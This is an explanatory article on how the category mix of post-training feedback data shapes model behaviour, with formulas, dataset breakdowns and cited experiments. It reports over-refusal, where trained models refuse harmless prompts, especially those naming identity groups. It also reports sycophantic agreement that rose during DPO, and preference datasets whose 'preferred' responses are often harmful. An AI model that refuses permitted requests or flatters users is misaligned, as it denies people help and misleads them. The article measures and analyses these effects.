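# How the Mix of Categories in Feedback Data Shapes What Alignment Training Changes

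## What is feedback data, and what does its mix consist of?

Feedback data is all the data that developers train a language model on after pretraining to shape its behavior. It includes example answers for the model to imitate, pairs of answers with one marked as better, and tasks that a program or another model can score. The mix is how much of this data falls into each category, such as mathematics, dangerous requests, English-language text, or tool use. It depends partly on what developers choose and partly on what data they can get, and public datasets cover the categories very unevenly.

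### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model has a lot of knowledge but is not very useful, a state that *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, calls "knowledge without behavior". If asked a question, such a model may well continue with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

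Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. It trains the model to reproduce example responses. Take a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue: the SFT item is that prompt plus one good answer, about air scattering short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

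$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the example answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, $\theta$ are the model's parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a token. The loss is small when the model gives every token of the example answer a high probability. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum.

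Developers collect preference pairs for qualities that are hard to demonstrate but easy to recognize. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from an online course on post-training, gives an example for the sky prompt in which the better response names Rayleigh scattering and the worse one vaguely mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". People don't have to judge the responses. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They built many of its pairs by taking the better response from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model.

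In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model $r$, which gives each response a single score, to the pairs. They fit it so that the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The language model then writes responses, and training raises their expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model produced by SFT.

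Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the solution of the RLHF problem, which one can write down exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In this formula $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\pi^*$ is the best possible trained model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drifting counts. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": to get exact probabilities, one divides the right-hand side by a number $Z(x)$ that makes them add up to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss on the pair itself. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the model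 in training gives to response $y$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

Training averages this loss over all pairs. Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss falls as the model makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$, compared with the reference.

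Many training recipes end with scored tasks. An item might consist of a problem, such as finding the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5, and its answer, 1, with no worked solution. The model tries the problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. Ettinger and colleagues score code by running tests on it and instruction following by checking each constraint. For open-ended chat, they use another language model to assign a score between 0 and 1.

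What a developer can mix depends on the training stage. SFT and DPO use fixed responses, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the responses, so the developer mixes only prompts and ways of scoring. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, considered a well-known preference dataset for its RLHF stage only as a source of prompts, not for its human labels.

Not every developer runs every stage. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* traces the recipes from 2022 to 2026. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on demonstrations, then trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning. By 2026, several labs train separate specialists in areas such as math, code and agentic work (acting through tools over several steps), then teach one general model to match each specialist in its area. DPO has mostly dropped out of the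 leading recipes. Labs use specialists partly because, when a single reinforcement learning run mixes math, code and agentic tasks, gains in one ability eventually come with losses in another. Specialists reduce that conflict, but developers still have to decide how many prompts each one gets in the final merge.

### Share, number and weight

Sort the training examples into $K$ categories. Category $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ examples, and $L_k(\theta)$ is the average loss on them. The average loss over the whole dataset is then

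$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, L_k(\theta), \qquad w_k = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

This notation separates three quantities that people often confuse. Category $k$ has $n_k$ examples, its share of the data is $n_k/N$, and its weight $w_k$ is how much its loss counts in what training minimizes. In plain training the weight equals the share, which is probably the source of the confusion, but a developer can set the weight to anything by multiplying the loss on some examples or by drawing them more often. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, defines the mixture as the probability of sampling from each domain.

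A category's weight in training can also differ from its share of the examples because answers vary in length. Many training programs average over tokens, so longer answers count for more. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) defines a category's weight as its share of tokens. Across the four customer datasets used in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), the number of trained tokens per example varied by a factor of about 20. If 2% of the examples in a dataset are safety examples, and these are short refusals a twentieth as long as the other examples, they contain about 0.1% of the tokens.

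In preference training and reinforcement learning, a category's influence also changes as the model improves. The DPO gradient scales each pair by how badly the model currently ranks it. Every pair starts with a factor of one half, which falls below 0.05 once the term inside $\sigma$ reaches 3, so easy categories lose influence as training continues. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same prompt, so a prompt contributes no gradient if all the attempts succeed or all fail. A category could therefore make up a third of the prompt list and have no influence because the model never gets one right.

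Suppose a developer has 100,000 SFT examples of equal length, 2,000 of which concern safety, and wants to raise safety's share of the loss from 2% to 12.5%. The developer can do this in at least four ways.

| Change | Distinct safety examples | Safety examples per pass | Other examples per pass | Safety share per pass | Safety weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% | 2% |
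| Collect 12,000 new safety examples | 14,000 | 14,000 | 98,000 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Show each safety example seven times | 2,000 | 14,000 | 98,000 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Delete 84,000 other examples | 2,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Multiply the loss on safety examples by seven | 2,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% | 12.5% |

A chart of the dataset would look the same for the three middle options, but only collecting adds new situations. Repeating and multiplying both give more weight to the same 2,000 examples and minimize the same weighted loss, though repeating spreads the extra weight over more training steps. Deleting leaves the safety data unchanged and shrinks the rest of the dataset. It also makes a pass over the data one seventh as long as after collecting or repeating, so if the model ends up safer, or worse at math, the cause may be shorter training rather than the larger share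 of safety data.

Two studies compared repeating examples with collecting new ones, and their results seem to conflict. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of training updates at 51,200 and found that Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 39% on three reasoning benchmarks after seeing 1,600 examples 32 times each, against 17% after seeing 51,200 examples once. O'Neill and colleagues found that new examples lowered the loss, while more than about two passes over the same data did not improve answers and weakened general instruction following. Differences in the training data may explain much of the conflict. Kopiczko and colleagues trained on long reasoning traces, and much of their gain came from models learning to finish their answers. The models completed 24% of answers after one pass and about 89% after 32. Repetition seems good at teaching the form of an answer. Neither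 study tested whether it also teaches a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since both repeated whole datasets rather than a small category within a large one.

### Four ways to sort the examples

A category is a group of examples with something in common. The four kinds that matter most for alignment are task type, harm type, language and setting. Task type separates math from code, creative writing or chat. Harm type divides safety data by what could go wrong, such as weapons, harassment or fraud. Setting is whether the model is answering a single question, holding a long conversation or doing an agentic task.

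Each example can be classified under every scheme, so gaps tend to occur in combinations of categories. If 2% of 100,000 examples concern safety and 5% are not in English, we would expect about 100 examples to be both. Over 20 languages and 10 harm types, that averages half an example per combination. A category can also be large in one stage of training and absent from the next. In the Olmo 3 data that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, tool use accounts for 227,579 of roughly 2.1 million SFT examples and none of the DPO pairs.

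An example's topic does not determine which way it pushes the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used a language model to check two popular preference datasets. In one of them, PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of two responses. Counting such pairs as safety data gives the right share for that category, but training on them could make the model less safe.

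### How researchers measure the effect

The main safety measure is the harmful response rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model fulfills. Kumar and colleagues, for example, send their models the requests from three public benchmarks and have another language model judge each reply. Lower is better, but a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero. For that reason they also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with a test called XSTest, which consists of innocent prompts that resemble dangerous ones. (Asking how to kill a computer process is the classic kind.)

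Capability scores show what else changed. They are accuracies on tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, or the share of programming problems that a model solves. Ettinger and colleagues ran their tests three times on each of 14 models and found a typical spread of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and only 0.2 on MMLU. A one-point gain on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that a new mix improved the model.

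### Does behavior follow the mix?

Training on one category of feedback data can also change behavior in another, which is called transfer, so the categories in the mix don't fully determine which behaviors training will change. Li and colleagues found that adding general instruction data also made a model better at predicting math and code answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an unwelcome case, in which an Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with its user more than doubled during DPO, although the data was neutral.

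Transfer matters most for requests that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data in subject, form or setting. A rare category has a small share of the data but does have examples. Where the data gives no clear guidance, a model tends to fall back on its pretraining prior, the behavior it leaned toward before any feedback. The formula for $\pi^*$ above contains an idealized version of this. If every response to a prompt has the same reward, the exponential term cancels and the best model responds to that prompt just as the reference model does. Real training differs from this ideal because a reward model gives some score to every response, even for prompts unlike any it was fitted on, and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

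Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data has four categories (math, code, instruction following and general chat) and none for safety. Yet when Ettinger and colleagues extended their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's training on this data from 750 steps to 2,300, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The chat prompts, some of them from real users, may have included enough risky requests to matter, or a model that reasons better may also be better at detecting harm. The training procedure matters as well as the mix. Kumar and colleagues kept the examples fixed but trained on easy pairs before hard ones and updated the reference model along the way. The harmful response rate on out-of-distribution requests fell by 13.6 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO. These results leave open how closely a model's behavior follows the mix category by category, and whether it generalizes beyond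 what the data covers and in which direction.

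## What do real feedback datasets contain?

Public feedback datasets consist mostly of factual questions, math and code. Dedicated safety data makes up 4% to 10% of each Olmo 3 mix that its developers itemized. Researchers who examined individual examples found that many "preferred" responses are no better than the rejected ones, and that over 40% of the preferred responses in one widely used safety dataset are harmful. Such counts are useful for finding problems, but they are a poor guide to how a model will behave unless someone also trains a model on the data and tests it.

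### The mixes that open developers publish

Ettinger and colleagues list the sources of Olmo 3's prompts. The family includes Instruct models, which answer directly, and Think models, which write out long reasoning first. Adding up the prompt counts gives these shares:

| Category | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Think (7B), SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 20.7% | 27.9% | 19.8% |
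| Math | 12.5% | 10.4% | 37.8% |
| Code | 15.3% | 16.0% | 29.5% |
| Science | 4.8% | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| Logic puzzles and checkable reasoning | 21.9% | none | none |
| Tool use | 10.6% | none | none |
| Safety | 5.1% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Multilingual | 4.6% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Other | 4.4% | 19.4% | 0.2% |
| Total prompts | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 2,268,468 |

These categories are rough because the developers sort prompts by source, not content. The chat row for Instruct SFT includes 302,406 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and some of those surely involve code, math or risky requests. The safety row draws on only three datasets (CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak), which the developers carried over from an earlier recipe called Tülu 3. Any type of harm missing from those three is also missing from both recipes' dedicated safety data. The math in the Think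 mix is less varied than its share suggests, since most of it is roughly 47,000 problems with 16 solutions each.

To decide what to include, Ettinger and colleagues trained each test model on 100,000 base examples plus up to 100,000 from one category. Nearly every dataset helped on at least one benchmark, so they kept a portion of each. Their published comparisons include no safety benchmark, so the comparisons don't show why they made safety examples 5% of the Instruct SFT data.

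Developers sometimes change a mix to reduce a behavior they dislike. The previous generation's report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), describes an SFT mix of 939,104 prompts. The developers noticed that synthetic prompts mentioning a date cutoff were associated with models inventing cutoffs and opening answers with "As an AI language model". They filtered out those prompts for some later models, whose mix had 866,138 prompts.

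Publishing the data lets other researchers repeat the training. *Alignment Pretraining* reused Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a test of methods for detecting a model's training data, ran those two stages and the reinforcement learning stage. For the reinforcement learning stage, it drew test items only from prompts whose attempts got different scores, because prompts whose attempts all score the same contribute no gradient.

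*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs, often because of licensing or intellectual property concerns. Without the pairs, nobody outside the company can count the categories, check the labels or retrain a model with part of the data left out. A lab may reveal a single fact, as Anthropic did about the chat-only safety data behind Claude 4, but auditors have to work with open datasets. Two of the datasets discussed below come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both are several years old.

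### What the examples are about

Djuhera and colleagues labeled every example in five open DPO datasets. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to assign each prompt one of 12 task types and rate its difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model to score both responses. They also trained the same models on each dataset with the same settings. The last column below gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score over 14 benchmarks after training on each dataset, compared with 50.1 before DPO.

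| Dataset | Size | Information seeking | Math | Code | Average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | 38.3% | 16.7% | 12.4% | 54.0 |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | 37.6% | 28.9% | 8.5% | 52.1 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | 49.1% | 3.6% | 13.4% | 51.4 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 prompts | 50.8% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 50.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.2 |

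In the four general datasets, editing, planning, brainstorming and role-play each make up 1% to 6% of the examples. The datasets are 96% to 99% English, except for TuluDPO, which has about 12% in other languages, mainly French and German. Automatic labelling classified 95% to 98% of the examples in each dataset as safe, so few involve dangerous requests.

Djuhera and colleagues ignored language and safety when they later selected data, because they had found that neither correlated significantly with performance. But none of the 14 benchmarks tests safety or a language other than English, so their results don't show whether a different share of either would change how safely a model behaves.

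Examples can also be sorted by the human value they involve. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, built a list of seven values from articles in philosophy and ethics journals. Five researchers then labeled 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset:

- information seeking, such as where to get a flu shot (37.0%)
- wisdom and knowledge, such as which branch of the military is largest (30.8%)
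- duty and accountability (9.5%)
- civility and tolerance (7.6%)
- empathy and helpfulness (6.1%)
- well-being and peace (5.9%)
- justice and human or animal rights (3.1%)

In a trial on 200 conversations, their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. They used the labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model. They then ran it on the whole Anthropic dataset, on OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, which contains answers to questions, and on Alpaca GPT-4, which contains demonstrations but no preference pairs.

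| Value | Anthropic, preferred | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The broad pattern is believable, but the smallest numbers are imprecise. People agreed with 84% of the 500 classifier labels they checked. With that error rate, we can conclude only that a category with a share of 0.04%, or about 8 of WebGPT's 19,578 texts, is very rare. Even in the Anthropic data, the classifier found justice about half as often as the human labelers had in their sample.

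### Are the preferred responses better?

Preference training relies on the response marked as better actually being better. In the four general datasets that Djuhera and colleagues studied, their reward model's ranking differed from the label on 20% to 30% of pairs. Some of these mismatches are probably the reward model's errors. The reward model also isn't a fully independent check, because its training data included UltraFeedback, one of the datasets under test. Still, removing the mismatched pairs raised the Llama model's average score by 0.5 to 1.5 points on each of the five datasets, even though it left less training data. This is decent evidence that many of the labels were wrong or close to arbitrary.

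Djuhera and colleagues used these labels to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt that wasn't very easy and a preferred response that outscored the rejected one. They then dropped the pairs with the lowest-scoring preferred responses and removed duplicates. Llama scored 54.2 when trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs, barely above the 54.0 it scored with TuluDPO. Filtering for quality also changed the mix. Reasoning made up 5.6% of UltraMix, compared with 9.1% of TuluDPO, and information seeking made up 31%, compared with 38%.

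They next added 17,000 math and code pairs, which raised the score to 55.4, and then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, which raised it to 56.0. The final dataset is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and also beat it on seven other models. Filtering only by prompt quality, or only by the reward model's agreement, gave worse results than using TuluDPO unfiltered.

According to the published breakdown by source, the last version dropped about 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs and added about 12,000 TuluDPO pairs. The net increase was only 3,000 pairs, 1.6% of the data, but the change in sources suggests that the final gain shouldn't be credited to 3,000 extra pairs alone.

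The labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset have a more serious problem. For its "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two responses, which made the other one "preferred". Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred responses in this part. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. (PKU-SafeRLHF has the same flaw.)

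Only one person labeled each conversation, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the dataset's name and its contents is too large for labeling error to explain. The harmless part is about 27% of the dataset, and if the sample is representative, acceptable safety responses make up only about 3% of the whole. The provocations range from questions about alphabet soup to violent crime, and the dataset has no severity labels that would let a developer give the serious ones more weight.

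### Does a count predict what a model learns?

Obi and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few examples of a value may do badly in situations that call for that value. They didn't train an assistant to test this, and the percentages alone can't show whether it is true for preference data. Preference training teaches a model from the difference between two responses, and justice appears in 1.76% of both the preferred and the rejected texts. A pair in which one response defends someone's rights and the other mocks those rights could teach a model a lot about justice, even though both texts might get the same label.

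The two columns also match partly because Obi and colleagues labeled whole conversations, including the user's words, which are the same for both responses. Their classifier read at most 128 tokens, so in a long conversation it may never have reached the response that differed. The percentages therefore mostly describe what people asked about. They are more informative for demonstrations like Alpaca's, where the model learns to reproduce the response.

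Olmo 3's safety scores don't follow the share of safety data either. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 89.5 on safety and the Think model of the same size scored 65.8, although both mixes used the same three safety datasets in similar shares. The responses in the two mixes differed, and Instruct's training started from the Think model, so Instruct had trained on both sets of safety data. DPO then used a mix with twice the share of safety prompts. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score rose only from 89.5 to 89.9, and the 32-billion-parameter version's fell from 92.1 to 88.9. The scores were already high, which left little room to improve, but a rule that more safety data means more safety would not have predicted a fall.

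Math makes up a larger share of ORPO than of TuluDPO, but TuluDPO has over three times as many math pairs. Both the Llama model and a Qwen model did better on competition problems after training on TuluDPO, and better on grade-school problems after training on ORPO. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share, which fits the competition results but not the grade-school ones.

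Chehbouni and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they changed the data and retrained. They trained three small, older models with no extensive safety training (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) on each of three versions of the Anthropic dataset: the helpful part only, the full dataset, and the full dataset minus prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They measured how often the models refused the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest.

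| Model | Prompts refused | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-2 | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| Pythia | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| OPT | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Adding the harmless part clearly taught the models to refuse, even though few of its preferred responses are proper refusals. The models also seem to have picked up the flaws in those responses. After training on the full dataset, 20% of GPT-2's outputs contained the word "sorry", compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. The word often appeared in replies that weren't refusals, such as claims not to understand the question. Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry", so some of the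 apparent safety gain may come from counting these replies as refusals.

The audit had also found that terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part, and "old" and "young" in the helpful part. To see whether this mattered, the researchers inserted each identity term into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those about young people. Removing prompts with identity terms from the training data lowered refusals for almost every group, which supports the idea that the model had learned to associate the terms themselves with harm. But the filter also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three models, so part of its effect may come from removing safety data.

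## Do the task types in the data decide which abilities improve?

The task types in the data only partly decide which abilities improve. In supervised fine-tuning, a model gets better at math as the number of math examples grows, and math's share of the data matters much less. In reinforcement learning, training on one task type often improves performance on others, and basic math improves after training on almost anything. Performance on logic puzzles improves mainly when the model trains on them directly.

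### Mixing math, code and chat

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, trained LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on three SFT datasets: 110,142 solutions to grade-school math problems, 20,022 coding examples and 86,060 chat conversations. They trained on each dataset alone and on all three together, using all of the data or a quarter of it, a sixteenth, and so on. Because they cut all three datasets equally, the combined data was always about 51% math, 9% code and 40% chat. The scores below are the percentages of test problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved.

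| Data used | Math examples | Math score, math only | Math score, mixed | Code examples | Code score, code only | Code score, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 110,142 | 49.1 | 47.5 | 20,022 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| 1/4 | 27,535 | 43.4 | 42.0 | 5,005 | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| 1/16 | 6,883 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 1,251 | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| 1/64 | 1,720 | 22.7 | 25.8 | 312 | 9.1 | 14.6 |
| 1/256 | 430 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 78 | 5.5 | 11.4 |

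Mixing the datasets helped when data was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful. For math, the number of examples clearly mattered more than their share of the mix. Adding the other two datasets halved math's share and lowered the math score by 1.6 points, while cutting the math data to a quarter lowered it by 5.7. The code scores are much noisier because the code test has only 164 problems.

Dong and colleagues credit the variety of the chat data for the gains at small sizes, because the gains remained after they removed conversations about code or math. Removing those conversations also reduced the conflict at large sizes. They think code in the chat data acts as noise because it looks different from code in the coding dataset.

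They also varied the ratio of the data types. In one test, they held the chat data at about 1,340 conversations and raised the math and code data from about 500 examples to 130,000. Chat's share fell from 73% to 1%, yet the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, hardly changed. Chat ability seems to need about a thousand examples and to improve slowly after that. The equivalent test for math changed the mix less, with math's share falling from 84% to 51%. Math scores also barely changed, but code scores fluctuated.

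For math and chat, it is fair to say that the amount of data matters and the ratio doesn't, but this doesn't hold for code. Dong and colleagues also tested mixes with equal numbers of examples from each dataset. At the 1/16 size, this raised the code data from 1,251 examples (9% of the mix) to 6,883 (33%), but the code score stayed at about 9.

### Keeping a small part of the old data

Training on the datasets one after another caused forgetting. When the 7-billion-parameter model learned code, then math, then chat, its math score was 31.4, compared with 47.5 when it learned all three together. But mixing all three hurt chat, especially in the largest model, whose MT-Bench score was 6.07 out of 10 after mixing and 6.63 after training on chat data alone.

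Dong and colleagues' remedy trains the model in two stages, first on all the math and code, then on all the chat data plus a small fraction of the same math and code examples. With a fraction of 1/256, the second stage includes 430 math and 78 code examples, about 0.6% of its data. The table compares this with full mixing and with the same two stages without the repeated math and code examples.

| Model and method | Math | Code | Chat |
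|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, everything mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 |
| 7B, two stages, no reminder | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 |
| 7B, two stages, 1/256 reminder | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 |
| 33B, everything mixed | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| 33B, two stages, no reminder | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
| 33B, two stages, 1/256 reminder | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

Including 430 math examples in the last stage of training recovered nearly all of the large model's lost math ability without weakening its chat ability. The smaller model still lost some math ability. A fresh model learns very little from 430 math examples (it scores 12.7), but here they preserved what the model had learned from 110,142. A category's share of the last stage of training can therefore be a very misleading measure of the model's ability in that category.

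### Transfer between domains in reinforcement learning

The models in that study are old and weak by current standards, and newer work mostly uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: math, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each domain separately and on all 18,000 problems together.

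Math, code and science improved after training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on their own problems. The mixed model matched or beat the single-domain models, even though each domain's share had fallen from 100% to 17%. This fits the SFT result that share matters little when the number of examples stays the same, though the mixed dataset was also six times as large.

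Cheng and colleagues suspect that math, code and science improve with training on other domains because pretraining already covers them heavily, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out ability the model already has. Difficulty also matters. Competition math gained less from other domains than easier math did. When the researchers kept only the harder math problems for training, which left the task types unchanged, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a math competition, rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on simple programming problems fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

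In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model, and 5,000 problems per domain. The table gives accuracy on each kind of test.

| Trained on | Math | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training step | 36–42 | 8–11 | 20–22 | 2–3 |
| Math | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 |
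| Puzzles | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 |

The math column probably exaggerates how much reasoning transfers. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so a starting score of 8 to 11 is well below the 25 expected from guessing and suggests that the model often gave no readable answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same base model at 71.6 on the same math test, not 40, and sorted its errors before and after reinforcement learning on math. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, a real gain but much smaller than 25 points. Formatting can't explain the logic column, though. Only the logic data raised the logic score to 97.7, even though any of the four datasets could have taught the model to format its answers.

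Math improves easily when models train on other tasks, but training on math does little to improve other tasks, according to Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Transferability for General Reasoning*. With 1,000 problems per domain, training on tables raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, while training on math raised it by only 5.0. Some transfer is hard to predict from the names of the tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that models trained on games did poorly at the games but improved by 21.8% at algebra.

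The order of training can also matter a lot. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained on math, science and logic together and in all six possible sequences. Average accuracy was 71.9% for the mix and between 56.3% and 70.0% for the sequences. The worst sequence, science, math, logic, left logic at 63.8%, compared with 95.4% in the mix, even though logic was trained last. In Dong and colleagues' SFT runs, the last ability trained was usually the best preserved, but that pattern doesn't carry over reliably. Mixing wasn't best for math, which reached its highest score (84.0%) in the sequence logic, math, science.

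### Chat prompts and preference data

Feedback datasets also differ in how responses are scored, and most comparisons change the prompts and the scoring together. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts, with each set drawn from math, web questions (mostly science), chat or a mixture, and scored the responses with either an answer checker or a reward model. The chat score below is a win rate on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares responses.

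| Prompts | Scored by | Math | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Math | answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Math | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Half math, half chat | reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat prompts improved math almost as much as math prompts did. The chat prompts came from UltraFeedback, which includes some code and a little math. But the math prompts included almost no programming and raised the code score as much as the chat prompts did, so most of the improvement across task types looks like transfer. Competition math is again a partial exception, with an AIME score of 14.3 after math training with the checker and 11.7 after chat training.

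Chat quality, by contrast, rose with the share of chat prompts. It also depended on the scoring method. On web questions, replacing the checker with a reward model raised the chat score from 35.1 to 47.8.

Yin and colleagues also trained on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts. The chat score rose from 34.8 to 46.4 to 61.2, while the math score was already 76.4 with 1,000 prompts. The larger sets also got more training steps, so some of the apparent benefit of more data is probably a benefit of longer training. The half-and-half run had only 2,500 chat prompts, which made up half its data, but it trained for twice as many steps as the 3,000-prompt run and had a higher chat score (54.0 against 46.4).

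There is less evidence on task types for preference pairs. Djuhera and colleagues improved UltraMix by adding math and code pairs, but that changed the dataset's size as well as its mix. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred responses and less on the quality of the rejected ones. A larger share of math pairs is therefore unlikely to help much if their preferred answers are poor.

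### Composition and the rate of improvement

A mix could affect how quickly an ability improves with more data, as well as how good it is at a given size. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, studied this for pretraining. Standard scaling laws predict a model's loss from its number of parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$, regardless of what the tokens are about. Hamidieh and colleagues add the mix. For a given benchmark,

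$$L = L_\infty + A P^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} \prod_k (s_k D)^{-\gamma_k s_k}$$

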